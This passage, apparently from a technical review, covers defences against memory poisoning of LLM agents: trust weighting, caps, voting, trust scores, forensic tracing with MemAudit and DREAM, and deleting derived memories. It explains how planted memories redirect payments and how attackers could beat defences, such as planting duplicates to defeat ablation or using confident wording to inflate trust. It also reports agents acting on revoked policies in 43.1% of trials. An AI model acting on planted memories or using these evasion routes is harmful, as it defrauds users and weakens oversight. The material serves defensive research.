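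In the second store, the ranking kept all the needed evidence from the model, even though there was no attack. The agent said it did not know in 96% of its answers, which is safer than giving false ones. Karunanidhi points out that the ranking could be used to deny service, since anyone who can route genuine information through an untrusted channel can prevent the agent from retrieving it. A developer could do the same by accident by labelling a legitimate source too cautiously. Karunanidhi estimates that an agent that gets 10% of its evidence from untrusted channels would be unable to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The share could be far higher for an email assistant, because most of what it remembers comes from other people.

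The stronger setting is so harsh because an untrusted memory scores 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points less than one from the user's conversations, while similarity can contribute at most 0.45. A trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.245 = 0.47, which beats even a perfect untrusted match. Karunanidhi describes the result as a hard exclusion filter. But planted memories still took 8.8% of the places in the original test, or about 1.3 of the 15 for each question, probably because their wording was so close to the questions. Honest evidence was less similar to the questions, and none of it was selected when it was untrusted. The penalty can therefore harm honest sources more than it harms an attacker who anticipates the question.

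Karunanidhi concludes from arithmetic that no weight would work in a store like this one, since the experiment tested only two settings. Intermediate weights of w_t = 0.25 and w_s = 0.50 would give a margin of 0.35, just enough to offset the planted memories' average advantage. But an honest untrusted memory would then also need a similarity advantage of more than 0.35 over the trusted memories competing with it. The attacker could respond by refining the planted text, which nobody did in this test. An embedding model that spread similarities more widely might leave more room for a useful setting.

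### A cap on untrusted memories

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved material can be untrusted, instead of subtracting points from each untrusted memory. For example, a system that retrieves 15 memories could reserve 12 places for the best trusted ones and leave at most three for the best untrusted ones. An attacker could not fill more than three places, however similar the planted text was to the request, and untrusted evidence could still reach the model.

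Karunanidhi has neither built nor tested such a cap, and no later test seems to have appeared by November 2026. Existing results suggest that the size of the cap would matter a great deal. In the original attack, the planted memories filled three of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have let in a single false memory. That memory would probably have displaced any honest untrusted memory, because the cap reserves space for untrusted memories whether or not they are true, and the planted ones were more similar to the question than the genuine evidence was.

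A cap also has to cover every route into the context window, because a limit on search results alone would miss planted text that enters another way. In one case that Yang and colleagues traced, the memory system Memora retrieved 12 facts, none of them planted, but it also added seven linked episodes, one of which contained the attacker's text. In Letta, another memory system, an instruction planted in the first session entered a block of memory that the model always receives, and it was still there before session 20.

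### Answering from each memory separately

Even one false memory can determine the answer if the model reads it alongside everything else. To limit this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers questions from documents found by a search, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into small groups, often of one passage each. The model answers the question separately from each group, and the system combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer, even if it contains an instruction to ignore everything else.

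The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. Suppose a user asks which day a supplier usually delivers, and the agent retrieves 12 trusted memories and at most three untrusted ones. Eight trusted memories point to Tuesday and four to Thursday. If all three untrusted memories are false and support Thursday, Tuesday still wins by 8 to 7. In general, the result can't flip if

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > number of untrusted votes

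Here 8 − 4 = 4, which is greater than 3, but a fourth untrusted vote would produce a tie. This condition is a certificate, meaning it proves that the result holds whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than the stated number of votes. A cap on untrusted memories would supply that number.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Tuesday" and "They deliver on Tuesdays" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer and keep only those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords, without the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it answers from each passage separately.

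Xiang and colleagues tested these methods with ten retrieved web passages, of which the attacker could control one. They could certify a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and for 26–38% of questions requiring short written answers. Accuracy without an attack was usually close to that of a standard system. The guarantee disappeared when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

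### When only one memory has the answer

Many web pages may repeat the answer to a common question, but an agent's memory may contain a private fact only once. If the user asks for a supplier's account number, one of 12 trusted memories might contain 0926 while the other 11 concern deliveries and prices. If the model answers from each memory separately and the most common answer wins, those 11 would each produce "I don't know". With these responses excluded, three planted memories containing 4471 would win by 3 to 1, and even one would produce a tie. If the system counted "I don't know" as a vote, it would win with 11 votes, and the user would get neither the false number nor the true one.

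Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a robust answer is possible only when useful, benign passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone. Memory systems that merge duplicates make such a majority less likely. Sharma recommends rejecting near-duplicates to limit how many copies an attacker can plant, but the same rule may leave only one passage supporting each true fact.

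RobustRAG also assumes that one passage is enough to answer the question. If the user asks how much the company paid a supplier over the year, each memory may record only one payment, and a vote between these partial answers would be meaningless. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but leave this to future work.

Sharma's SMSR applies a version of this approach to agents' memories, using sampling and voting. To keep the guaranteed limit on attack success at about 10%, the system needs 21 candidate memories if one is planted, 39 if two are and 57 if three are. The results also depend on how votes are counted. In one test on 15 questions, the attacker won 93.3% of the votes when only identically worded answers were counted together, because the false answers matched exactly while the honest answers varied in wording. Grouping the same answers by meaning cut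 this to 13.3%.

### Looking for memories that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a search for the largest set of documents that do not contradict one another. The model answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest consistent set, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The first model then answers again from those documents together, so it can combine information from several of them.

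The method was designed for web search, but an agent could apply it to memories by ranking them with provenance labels. In the supplier example, the 11 irrelevant memories contradict neither account number. They form a consistent set of 14 with the three planted notes and a set of 12 with the one true note, so the system would keep the false number. If there were only one planted note, both sets would contain 12, and the system would keep the true number because the trusted note ranks higher.

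The method's proof covers cases where at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted, and three in 15 is exactly a fifth. But the proof also assumes that false answers usually contradict honest ones, which isn't true when most honest answers are "I don't know".

Unlike Karunanidhi's stronger weight, this method would keep untrusted memories that nothing contradicted. The agent could then still use such a memory when it had no other evidence, but the method would also keep false memories that nothing contradicted.

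*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings instead of written answers. It forms many small subsets of the retrieved texts and picks one that is close in meaning to more than half of the others. This requires most of the subsets to be free of planted text. With ten texts, two of them planted, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are, which is fewer than half. On one benchmark with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the method achieved 71% accuracy and cut attack success to 1%.

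The proof limits how far planted texts can shift the combined embedding, but this is weak protection for an account number. Two notes that differ only in the last four digits of the number have almost the same embedding, so a small shift could be enough to replace the true number with the false one.

All these methods depend on counting sources correctly. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) tested an attacker who controlled one source and used it to issue several records of a false value. The system could certify the false value if it counted each record as a vote, but counting one vote for each authenticated party prevented this. The true value then won whenever the attacker controlled fewer than half of the parties, so withstanding one compromised party requires at least three parties in total. This rule is difficult to apply to web pages because it is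 hard to find out who controls each one.

### Trust scores and time decay

A label based on the channel treats every untrusted memory alike. Some systems instead give each memory its own trust score and update it over time. In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested such scores in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using agents that look up patients' records. The attacker was an ordinary user of a shared memory, so this was not indirect prompt injection. The attacker told the agent to use one patient's record in place of another's, which could lead a doctor to read the wrong medical history.

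The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the memory was empty, but only about 7% of the time when it already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. Retrieving ten memories instead of three weakened this protection and raised attack success to 38%, because more of the planted memories reached the model. These tests used a single pair of patients.

For the defence, a model scored each candidate memory from 0 to 1, based partly on whether the generated code was safe and relevant to the question. The system also searched for typical attack phrases and compared the agent's answers with the correct answers in the test data, which a deployed agent would not have. It stored only memories with high scores. Scores fell with age, and retrieval ignored any memory whose score had dropped too low.

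The two models behaved very differently:

- With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones. The store was safe because it was empty.
- With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each one the maximum score of 1.0. Of these, 54 were malicious.

A retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of the 54. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues call the defence a "confidence filter" because well-written attacks passed when the model assigned them high confidence. They had expected planted memories to drop out gradually as their scores fell, but did not see this in either run.

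Time decay could even help an attacker. Suppose trust halves every year, and the supplier's real account number entered the store two years ago with a score of 1.0, which has now fallen to 0.25. A false number planted three weeks ago with an initial score of 0.5 still scores about 0.48, so it outranks the real one. An account number stays correct until the supplier changes it, although old information is more likely to be out of date.

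Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured how easily wording can inflate a trust score. Singh's system gives each possible value of a fact a probability and updates the probabilities as new statements arrive. It estimates a statement's reliability partly from its language, so "definitely" counts for more than "I think". A confidently worded false statement received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore limits the reliability of each statement to that of its source:

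reliability = min(provenance, content)

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an account number is either 0926 or 4471 and the agent is 90% sure it is 0926, so the odds are 9 to 1 against 4471. Under Bayes' rule, a report of 4471 with reliability r multiplies the odds in its favour by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.96 the factor is 24, and one report makes 4471 the more likely number, at about 73%. At r = 0.5 the factor is 1, so no number of reports changes the odds. But at r = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, and six reports make 4471 more likely if the system treats them as independent. The limit on r for untrusted sources must therefore be very strict, or the system must recognise repeated reports from the same source.

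In Singh's test, an attacker who flooded the memory with false statements always succeeded against simpler systems but never against this rule. The rule still needs provenance tracking, which Singh has not implemented, to stop a web page's content from becoming more trusted when the agent summarises it.

Sources can also earn trust through their behaviour. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), an agent that writes to a shared memory starts with a trust score of 0.667 and gains trust as its contributions prove sound. One simulated attacker behaved well for 100 operations, reaching 0.902, before adding contradictory content. Its score eventually fell to 0.249 as bad contributions accumulated, but an attacker who needs just one false account number could succeed while the score was still high.

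Filters also affect users who are not under attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a filter that asked a language model whether to trust each retrieved memory. No memories had been planted, but the filter still withheld at least one on 14.9% of questions. A reviewer found good reason for only two of 50 sampled removals. Accuracy did not detectably fall, perhaps because the agent retrieved ten memories and rarely needed the missing one. Wrongly withholding a memory would be more serious when no other memory contains the answer.

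### Showing the source of a remembered claim

If an agent can't tell which of two account numbers is right, it can show the user where each came from. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a store that supports this: when a fact changes, the system adds the new version with its date and evidence and keeps the old one. A system that overwrote the old account number could show only the new one, and the user might not realise there was a conflict.

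The answer has to name the original source, because "from memory" or "from your weekly summary" would refer only to the agent's rewritten version and not to the web page it came from. If the web page is the only source, the answer should also state that no other record confirms the number. Even the page's address may mislead a user if the attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's.

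The agent may also name the wrong source. *ProvenAI* (2026) distinguishes the documents a system nominally used from those that affected its answer. A system can measure a document's effect by removing it and checking whether the answer changes. Testing 15 memories this way would mean generating 15 more answers, which may be too slow to do for every question. Removing one memory at a time can also miss planted copies. If three notes give the number as 4471, removing any one of them may leave the answer unchanged, so none would appear to have affected it. Removing all the notes from the same source together would avoid this, if the system had recorded that source.

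## Finding the planted memory after the damage appears

Suppose the supplier calls a month after the agent's payment to ask why the invoice is still unpaid. The company finds that the money went to the account ending in 4471. Someone has to work out which memories led the agent to use that account number, preferably before the agent pays the next invoice.

The memory store may have changed since the payment, because agents merge, rewrite and delete memories. The investigator therefore needs a copy of the store from the day of the payment and a record of which memories the model received. The investigator will probably need to find more than one memory, since Yang and colleagues saw planted content spread to other entries in all five memory systems they tested.

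### Starting from a known source

The search is easiest when the investigator already knows which source was bad. The supplier might report, for example, that criminals altered its website for a week in March. If the write log holds each memory's provenance label and derivation edges, a program can trace what came from the site:

1. List every memory written from the site during that week.
2. Add every memory that had one of these as an input.
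3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The first step of the search finds the agent's note about the account, and later steps find the weekly summary and anything written from it. The search needs no model calls. It also returns true information from the same site, such as the delivery terms.

The search fails wherever the log has a gap. If the agent saved 4471 in the contact database and later read it back as trusted data, the search can trace it back only as far as the database. Idan Habler told Help Net Security that the mixing of untrusted and trusted data is "incredibly hard to trace".

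Other details in the log can help when some information is missing. *MemShield*, a defence against coordinated poisoning, looks for groups of memories that share a writer, were written close together in time or came from similar contexts. An investigator who has found one planted memory could search for others in the same way. This works less well for a personal agent, because one program writes every memory and a single note from one web page does not form a group.

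### Starting from the payment

Often the investigator knows only that the payment was wrong. A useful check is to rerun the task with memory switched off. *Remembering More, Risking More* uses this comparison to separate violations caused by memory from those that occur without it. If the agent still pays 4471 without memory, the number must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a forged invoice.

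If a memory caused the damage, the investigator only needs to check the memories that the model received, which might be 15 out of 30,000. A text search for "4471" would probably find the planted memory in seconds. The search would fail if the attacker had disguised the digits, or if the memory had changed a decision without supplying any text.

The order of tool calls can narrow down which sessions to examine. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up where to send data by calling a memory tool. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to call that tool before the email tool, and the log shows this order. But an agent also looks up the account number before it pays a genuine invoice, so the same test would not single out the payment to 4471. The test also can't work if the software loads memories automatically, because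 the log then contains no call to the memory tool.

### Rerunning the task without a memory

Causal attribution tests each suspect by removing it and running the task again. Let h be a harm score, equal to 1 if the agent pays the wrong account and 0 otherwise. The influence of a memory m is

influence(m) = h(original run) − h(run without m)

A memory scores 1 if removing it prevents the wrong payment. Suppose two of the 15 memories contain the false number, the original note (A) and the weekly summary (B).

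| Memories with the false number | Agent's action | h |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Pays 4471 | 1 |
| B only | Pays 4471 | 1 |
| A only | Pays 4471 | 1 |
| Neither | Asks the user for the number | 0 |

Removing A alone changes nothing, so A's influence is 1 − 1 = 0, and the same is true of B. Only removing both reveals the cause, with an influence of 1 − 0 = 1.

*DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing K memories one at a time takes K full reruns. Each rerun has to generate and evaluate the agent's actions again. Testing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 reruns. With 15 memories, that means 15 reruns for single memories and 105 for pairs, or 300 and 2,100 model calls if each rerun needs 20. Testing all pairs in a store of 30,000 memories would take about 450 million reruns, so a record of what the model received is very valuable for narrowing the search.

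Models do not always act the same way twice, so the search needs more reruns. Suppose the agent pays 4471 in 80% of reruns with all 15 memories present. Removing an irrelevant memory would then appear to solve the problem 20% of the time, and testing 14 irrelevant memories once each would wrongly flag about three. Requiring three correct runs in a row before flagging a memory reduces the expected number to 14 × 0.2³, or about 0.1, but triples the number of reruns. The reruns also need a dummy payment tool and the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

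Giving the model each memory alone can catch duplicates with fewer reruns. Either A or B on its own would lead to the wrong payment, and 15 more reruns would find both. However, this test misses attacks that Gao and colleagues split across several records, since no record does any harm alone. Removing single records exposes a split attack, because the attack fails if any part is missing. An attacker could defeat both tests by planting two copies of each part. *MemIncept* describes an attack that relies on combining harmless-looking records, though not necessarily with duplicates.

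Even a clear result shows only which memories led to the payment, so the investigator still has to decide which of them is false. If the user had once told the agent to pay this supplier without asking, removing that genuine instruction would also have stopped the payment.

### MemAudit

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines reruns with a search for memories that conflict with the rest of the store. The auditor starts with one or more harmful events, access to the store, and a way to rerun the agent. MemAudit removes each memory retrieved in an event, reruns the task, and adds up the influence scores across all events.

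The second score covers the whole store. MemAudit links memories with similar meanings and uses a small language model to judge whether linked memories contradict each other. A memory's anomaly score is the sum, over its neighbours, of

contradiction × similarity

MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale, ranks memories by 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × anomaly, and removes those at the top. It makes all the removals at the end so that deleting one memory cannot distort the test of another.

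The tests used MINJA, an attack from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. It is not indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is a user who plants records by sending the agent ordinary queries. In a question-answering test, the planted records contained an instruction to change the letter of the answer whenever a question contained the word "food". In a shopping test, they led an agent looking for toothbrushes to buy a particular company's product. Planted records made up 20% of the store in the first test and 15% in the second. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

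| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Reruns only | Anomaly score only | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0 |
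| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 77.7 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Random deletion removed the same number of memories, so MemAudit clearly chose better than chance. But the results depend heavily on giving influence a weight of 0.6. Attacks succeeded 24–36% of the time with a weight of 0.4, and 19–40% of the time with 0.8. Tan and colleagues chose the best weight using the same tests they report, which a company investigating an unfamiliar attack could not do.

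The paper does not report MemAudit's recall or false positive rate. An attack success rate of zero means that MemAudit removed enough planted records to stop the attack, but it could still have missed some or deleted an unknown number of good memories. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that false positives could make an agent less useful.

MemAudit stopped working when planted records made up a larger share of the store. On the question task, attacks succeeded 40–70% of the time when a quarter of the records were planted, and 90–100% of the time when half were. On the shopping task, they succeeded 80–87% of the time when 24% were planted. Tan and colleagues explain that planted records support one another, so removing one has little effect and none of them looks unusual. They suggest restoring an earlier version of the store in such cases. The same problem could arise with a much smaller share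 of planted records if the copies concern one topic, as they did in Karunanidhi's test.

Suppose the store has two notes on the supplier's account number, a true one with 0926 and a planted one with 4471. They would have equal anomaly scores because they contradict each other. MemAudit's formula would still correctly rank the planted note first, because removing it prevents the wrong payment.

Now suppose there are three planted notes, and each contradicts the true one with a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.9. Each planted note has an anomaly score of 0.9, while the true note contradicts all three and scores 2.7. Removing any one note would not prevent the wrong payment, so every influence score is zero. MemAudit would rank the true note as the most suspicious and could delete the only correct record of the account.

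The auditor also needs to know what counts as harm. Tan and colleagues assume that the auditor doesn't know the attacker's goal, but their harm scores check for exactly the answer letters and the product that the attacker wanted. An investigator could write a similar rule for payments to 4471 after the supplier's call, but nobody would have known to write it before then.

### DREAM

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a system designed to avoid this dependence on a known failure by periodically checking the whole store and gradually weakening suspicious memories. It works on embeddings and does not use the text.

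DREAM adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and measures how the embedding responds. Let a be the cosine similarity between the original embedding and the noisy one, and b the similarity between the noisy one and the average of the whole store. The memory's stability score is

R = a + sigmoid((a − b) / 0.05) + exp(2(a − 1))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues expect planted memories to be more fragile and so to score lower. The third term depends only on a, although they present all three terms as separate kinds of evidence. It rises whenever a rises, so it ranks memories in the same order as the first term and cannot expose a planted memory that the first term misses.

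DREAM suspects any memory whose score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21% of memories fall below that line in every check, even in a store with no planted memories. The system therefore uses repeated checks to build up a suspicion level s, and also tracks c, which measures how far a memory has contributed to successful tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. Each memory has a weight w that multiplies its similarity score at retrieval, and a suspicious memory loses weight as follows:

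new w = w × exp(−0.4 × (1 + 10s) × (1 − c))

At a suspicion level of s = 0.5, one update leaves a memory with 9% of its weight if c = 0 and 79% if c = 0.9. The memory stays in the store, so an administrator could restore its weight after a mistake. Lower weights would have no effect in an agent that loads every memory into the context window.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on agents that answer general-knowledge questions or look up health records in two hospital datasets, eICU and MIMIC-III. They used MINJA and also AgentPoison, which optimises trigger phrases so that the agent retrieves a planted record when a phrase appears. The table gives results in per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.

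| Attack and task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100 | 2.1 | 70.8 | 85.0 |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100 | 0 | 54.6 | 62.3 |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60.0 | 0 | 26.2 | 61.2 |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7 | 1.6 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4 | 0 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| MINJA, general questions | 90.8 | 12.0 | 28.5 | 58.4 |

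DREAM also used 38% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than A-MemGuard, the consensus check described earlier. Liu and colleagues do not report recall or false positive rate either. The rise in accuracy suggests that DREAM kept most useful memories, but the comparison is with a poisoned agent, so it does not show how DREAM would affect a clean memory store.

The results change abruptly with the settings. On eICU, AgentPoison succeeded in 2.1% of attacks with the value of 0.4 in the formula for w. Raising that value speeds up the weakening, which ought to help, but 98.9% of attacks succeeded at 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.9, the rate fell to 0.5%. The general-question agent needed six times as much noise as the health-record agent. A developer would probably need examples of known attacks to find settings that work.

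DREAM has very little to detect in a plain false claim. AgentPoison's optimised phrases may give its records unusual embeddings, but notes that differ only in an account number do not have them, so the noise should affect the true and false notes almost equally. DREAM might even protect the false number, because the payment goes through and the task looks successful, which raises c and slows any later weakening until someone reports the loss. A true account number that the agent needs once a year is unlikely to get the same protection.

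### Attacks that develop slowly

Most of these methods examine one event or one memory at a time. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague studied how attacks develop over longer periods, using 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. The attacks were of four kinds: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift. The study appeared in the journal IEEE Access, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

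In an article republished by Stuff South Africa, Karimipour's colleague explains that slow drift and backdoors could escape evaluations that judged each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks made the agent's behaviour look worse, then better, before they succeeded. The researchers recommend testing an agent over a whole sequence of interactions. The article doesn't report how often step-by-step evaluation failed, and simulated attacks cannot show how common these attacks are in real use.

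The first visible error may come long after the planting, so a normal week in between does not show that earlier memories are safe. Slow drift also complicates reruns. Suppose a series of planted notes raises the largest payment the agent may make without asking from £500 to £1,000, then £2,000 and finally £5,000. If the agent wrongly pays £4,000, rerunning the task without the last note prevents the payment and correctly identifies that note. But the limit only falls back to £2,000, which was also planted. The investigator would have to trace the series back to the last limit the user actually set.

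### Waiting for someone to complain

In the supplier example, the agent's records show no failure and the bank accepted the payment, so the company first learns of the problem when the supplier complains. A rejected transfer or a user who notices an unfamiliar payee could also reveal it. If the company keeps its logs for 30 days and the supplier complains after 60, the investigator will know about the loss but may have no record of which memories the agent used.

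Some planted memories may never lead to a complaint. A promotional memory of the kind Microsoft described might slightly bias a recommendation, but a user who buys an adequate product has no reason to report anything. Other planted memories may take effect only after a request that nobody has made yet. In both cases MemAudit has no harmful event to rerun, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair failures that nobody detects.

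However good the attribution is, an investigation that starts from a noticed error can find only the planted memories that cause one. If 40% of planted memories cause an error that someone notices, and attribution finds 90% of those, it finds 36% of the total. Perfect attribution would raise this to only 40%.

Once the investigator has traced memory 4471 to a web page, they can sometimes use the write log to find every other memory from that site, including any that have not yet done harm. But a memory that the same attacker planted through an unrelated site will stay hidden until it causes damage that someone reports.

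## Deleting a planted memory and everything derived from it

Suppose the company in the supplier example traces the wrong payment to the agent's note about the new account and deletes the note. A month later, the agent pays the account ending in 4471 again because the number was also in the weekly summary and in a payment plan the agent had based on that summary.

### The removal set

To get rid of the false claim, the company has to remove every memory that the note may have influenced. If the system has recorded derivation edges, which link each memory to its inputs, the removal set for a planted memory m is

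R(m) = {m} ∪ {x : a path of derivation edges leads from m to x}

If the attacker planted several memories, the company removes the union of their sets. In this example, three of the five memories about the supplier are in the set.

| Memory | Inputs | In the removal set? | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note with the new account number | Web page | Yes | Deleted |
| Payment terms | User's message | No | Unchanged |
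| Invoice dates | Accounting system | No | Unchanged |
| Weekly summary of supplier details | Note, payment terms | Yes | Rebuilt from the payment terms |
| Payment plan | Weekly summary, invoice dates | Yes | Rebuilt from the new summary and the invoice dates |

The repair has four steps:

1. Quarantine the whole set so that the agent can't retrieve any of it, and end any session that has already loaded part of it.
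2. Delete the set from the store.
3. Rebuild the mixed memories from their clean inputs, starting with those closest to the planted note.
4. Test retrieval with the kinds of request that used to bring up the false claim, using a dummy payment tool.

The quarantine has to come first. If the agent can still retrieve the old payment plan while rewriting the summary, it might copy 4471 into the new version. The agent should also rebuild the summary from its inputs rather than edit the old one, because a model told to cut the sentence about 4471 might leave in a remark that the supplier's previous account is closed. The new payment plan will contain no account number, so the agent will have to look up the number in the accounting system or ask for it.

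Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure of this kind, *MemoRepair*, on records of agents that used tools and memory. They deleted, corrected or replaced a source and checked how much of the material derived from it the agent could still use. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, left 70–94% of the affected items available. MemoRepair left none, because it blocks everything reachable from the source before it starts rebuilding. Its design guarantees this result when the system has recorded every edge.

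Rebuilding was much less successful. After a deletion, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the items it classed as repairable on a benchmark of tool use and 5.1% on a benchmark of long-term memory. Attempting every possible repair took much more work and raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many of the derived items needed the deleted source, so the system had nothing to rebuild them from. A memory system that discards conversations after summarising them would have the same problem. It could delete the supplier summary, but it would no longer have the user's message about payment terms.

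Rebuilt items also need more than one check. A format check alone accepted 88.6% of bad items, and a test of task performance alone accepted 29.8%. The full set of checks accepted none, although Zhao and colleagues caution that passing doesn't guarantee that an item is correct.

### Missing links

If the system failed to record that the weekly summary drew on the note, a search of the graph would stop at the note, and both the summary and the payment plan would remain. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by removing edges from the graph before running the repair.

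| Edges missing (%) | Affected items still available (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 61.8 |

One missing edge can hide everything further along the chain, so losing a small share of the records leaves many items undeleted. The share of items left behind roughly fits 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹, where p is the share of edges missing, as would be expected if finding each item depended on about 19 edges all being present.

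Deleting everything derived from a planted memory requires links from that memory to the entries derived from it, and some systems never recorded them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that a system that merges its memories into lossy summaries may already have destroyed such links.

Searching the text for the false claim could find some of what the graph misses, but it can also miss text that only implies the claim and delete facts that should be kept. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later asks it to forget this. Removing the messages that mention Paris leaves earlier replies from which anyone could work out the city. Ohrimenko compared deleting by embedding similarity with following a graph that records which messages the model used to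 write each reply. With a loose similarity threshold, the model still answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on the facts it should have kept fell from 100% to 86%. Matching the graph's deletion rate required a threshold so loose that accuracy on the facts it should have kept fell to 25.8%.

The graph in that study covers only what the model wrote, so if the user separately mentions running beside the Seine, no edge connects that message to the one about Paris. Similarly, the removal set misses any copy of 4471 that a user typed into a later message.

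### Links that are too coarse

The safe way to avoid missing edges is to count everything in the context window as an input, as in the strict propagation rule for provenance labels. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how many good memories this rule deletes. They were interested in personal data that a user wants erased, but the removal set is the same. If a memory has f original messages behind it and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with probability of about

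(1 − p)^f

When 1% of messages are deleted, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In an experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote memories from ten long conversations. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory was based on an average of 181.5 messages, and deleting 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the memories. When it wrote from four messages at a time and read no earlier memories, the same deletion removed 3.8%.

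Memories written from four messages at a time also led to better answers, which scored 31.8 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 27.8 for whole-session summaries. This suggests that an agent can keep its derivation graph precise without becoming less useful, at least in conversations like these. Some memories, such as a report on a year's spending, need to draw on more than a few messages.

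The safe rule works poorly with Mem0's default settings, because Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts a memory. In a short test, deleting two messages left only one of 11 memories. In a longer test, three of 130 remained.

A less strict rule counted only the three inputs most similar to each memory. It kept far more memories, but for 13 of the 71 secrets, the deleted subject was still readable in the remaining memories. Where the original messages still exist, rewriting the affected memories works better. After the 1% deletion, the score for whole-session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the affected summaries from the remaining messages brought it back to 27.9. The rewriting took 19 minutes for 169 sessions.

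### Revoked memories that agents still follow

Many memory systems use soft revocation, which marks an outdated memory as invalid but keeps it in the store. Shen and colleagues tested whether the mark stops agents from acting on the memory. The outdated records were an organisation's own old policies, not memories planted by an attacker, so the results measure the effectiveness of revocation and not of an attack.

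The tests covered five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee), nine scenarios and nine models from six companies. In each scenario, an old record permitted a harmful action that a newer policy prohibited. For example, one old policy let staff send personal data to outside vendors, and another let a single operator transfer up to $1 million. The agent received an ordinary question, retrieved the closest records and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of scenario and model.

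In the main test, Shen and colleagues wrote both policies into each system that allowed it and revoked the old one. Two configurations still returned the old policy: Graphiti with its default settings, and Mem0 with its filter for expired memories switched off. Both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. The researchers suggest this was because the old policies tended to use more absolute wording. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They took it in no trials when a filter removed revoked records before retrieval. The table gives the percentage for each configuration.

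| Defence | Graphiti | Mem0, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| Instruction to ignore outdated facts | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| Check on the chosen action | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| Removing revoked records before retrieval | 0 | 0 |

The instruction made little difference because the model received only the text of the two policies, without their dates or revocation marks, so it could not reliably tell which was outdated. The check on the chosen action did better, but it had the text of the revoked policies to compare against, which Shen and colleagues say no deployed system would have.

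The unsafe-action rate ranged from 15% with Grok-4-Fast to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the flagship models were not consistently safer than the others. Agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials in the five scenarios where the system prompt explicitly prohibited it, compared with 81.0% in the four scenarios without such a rule. The two groups of scenarios differed in other ways, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

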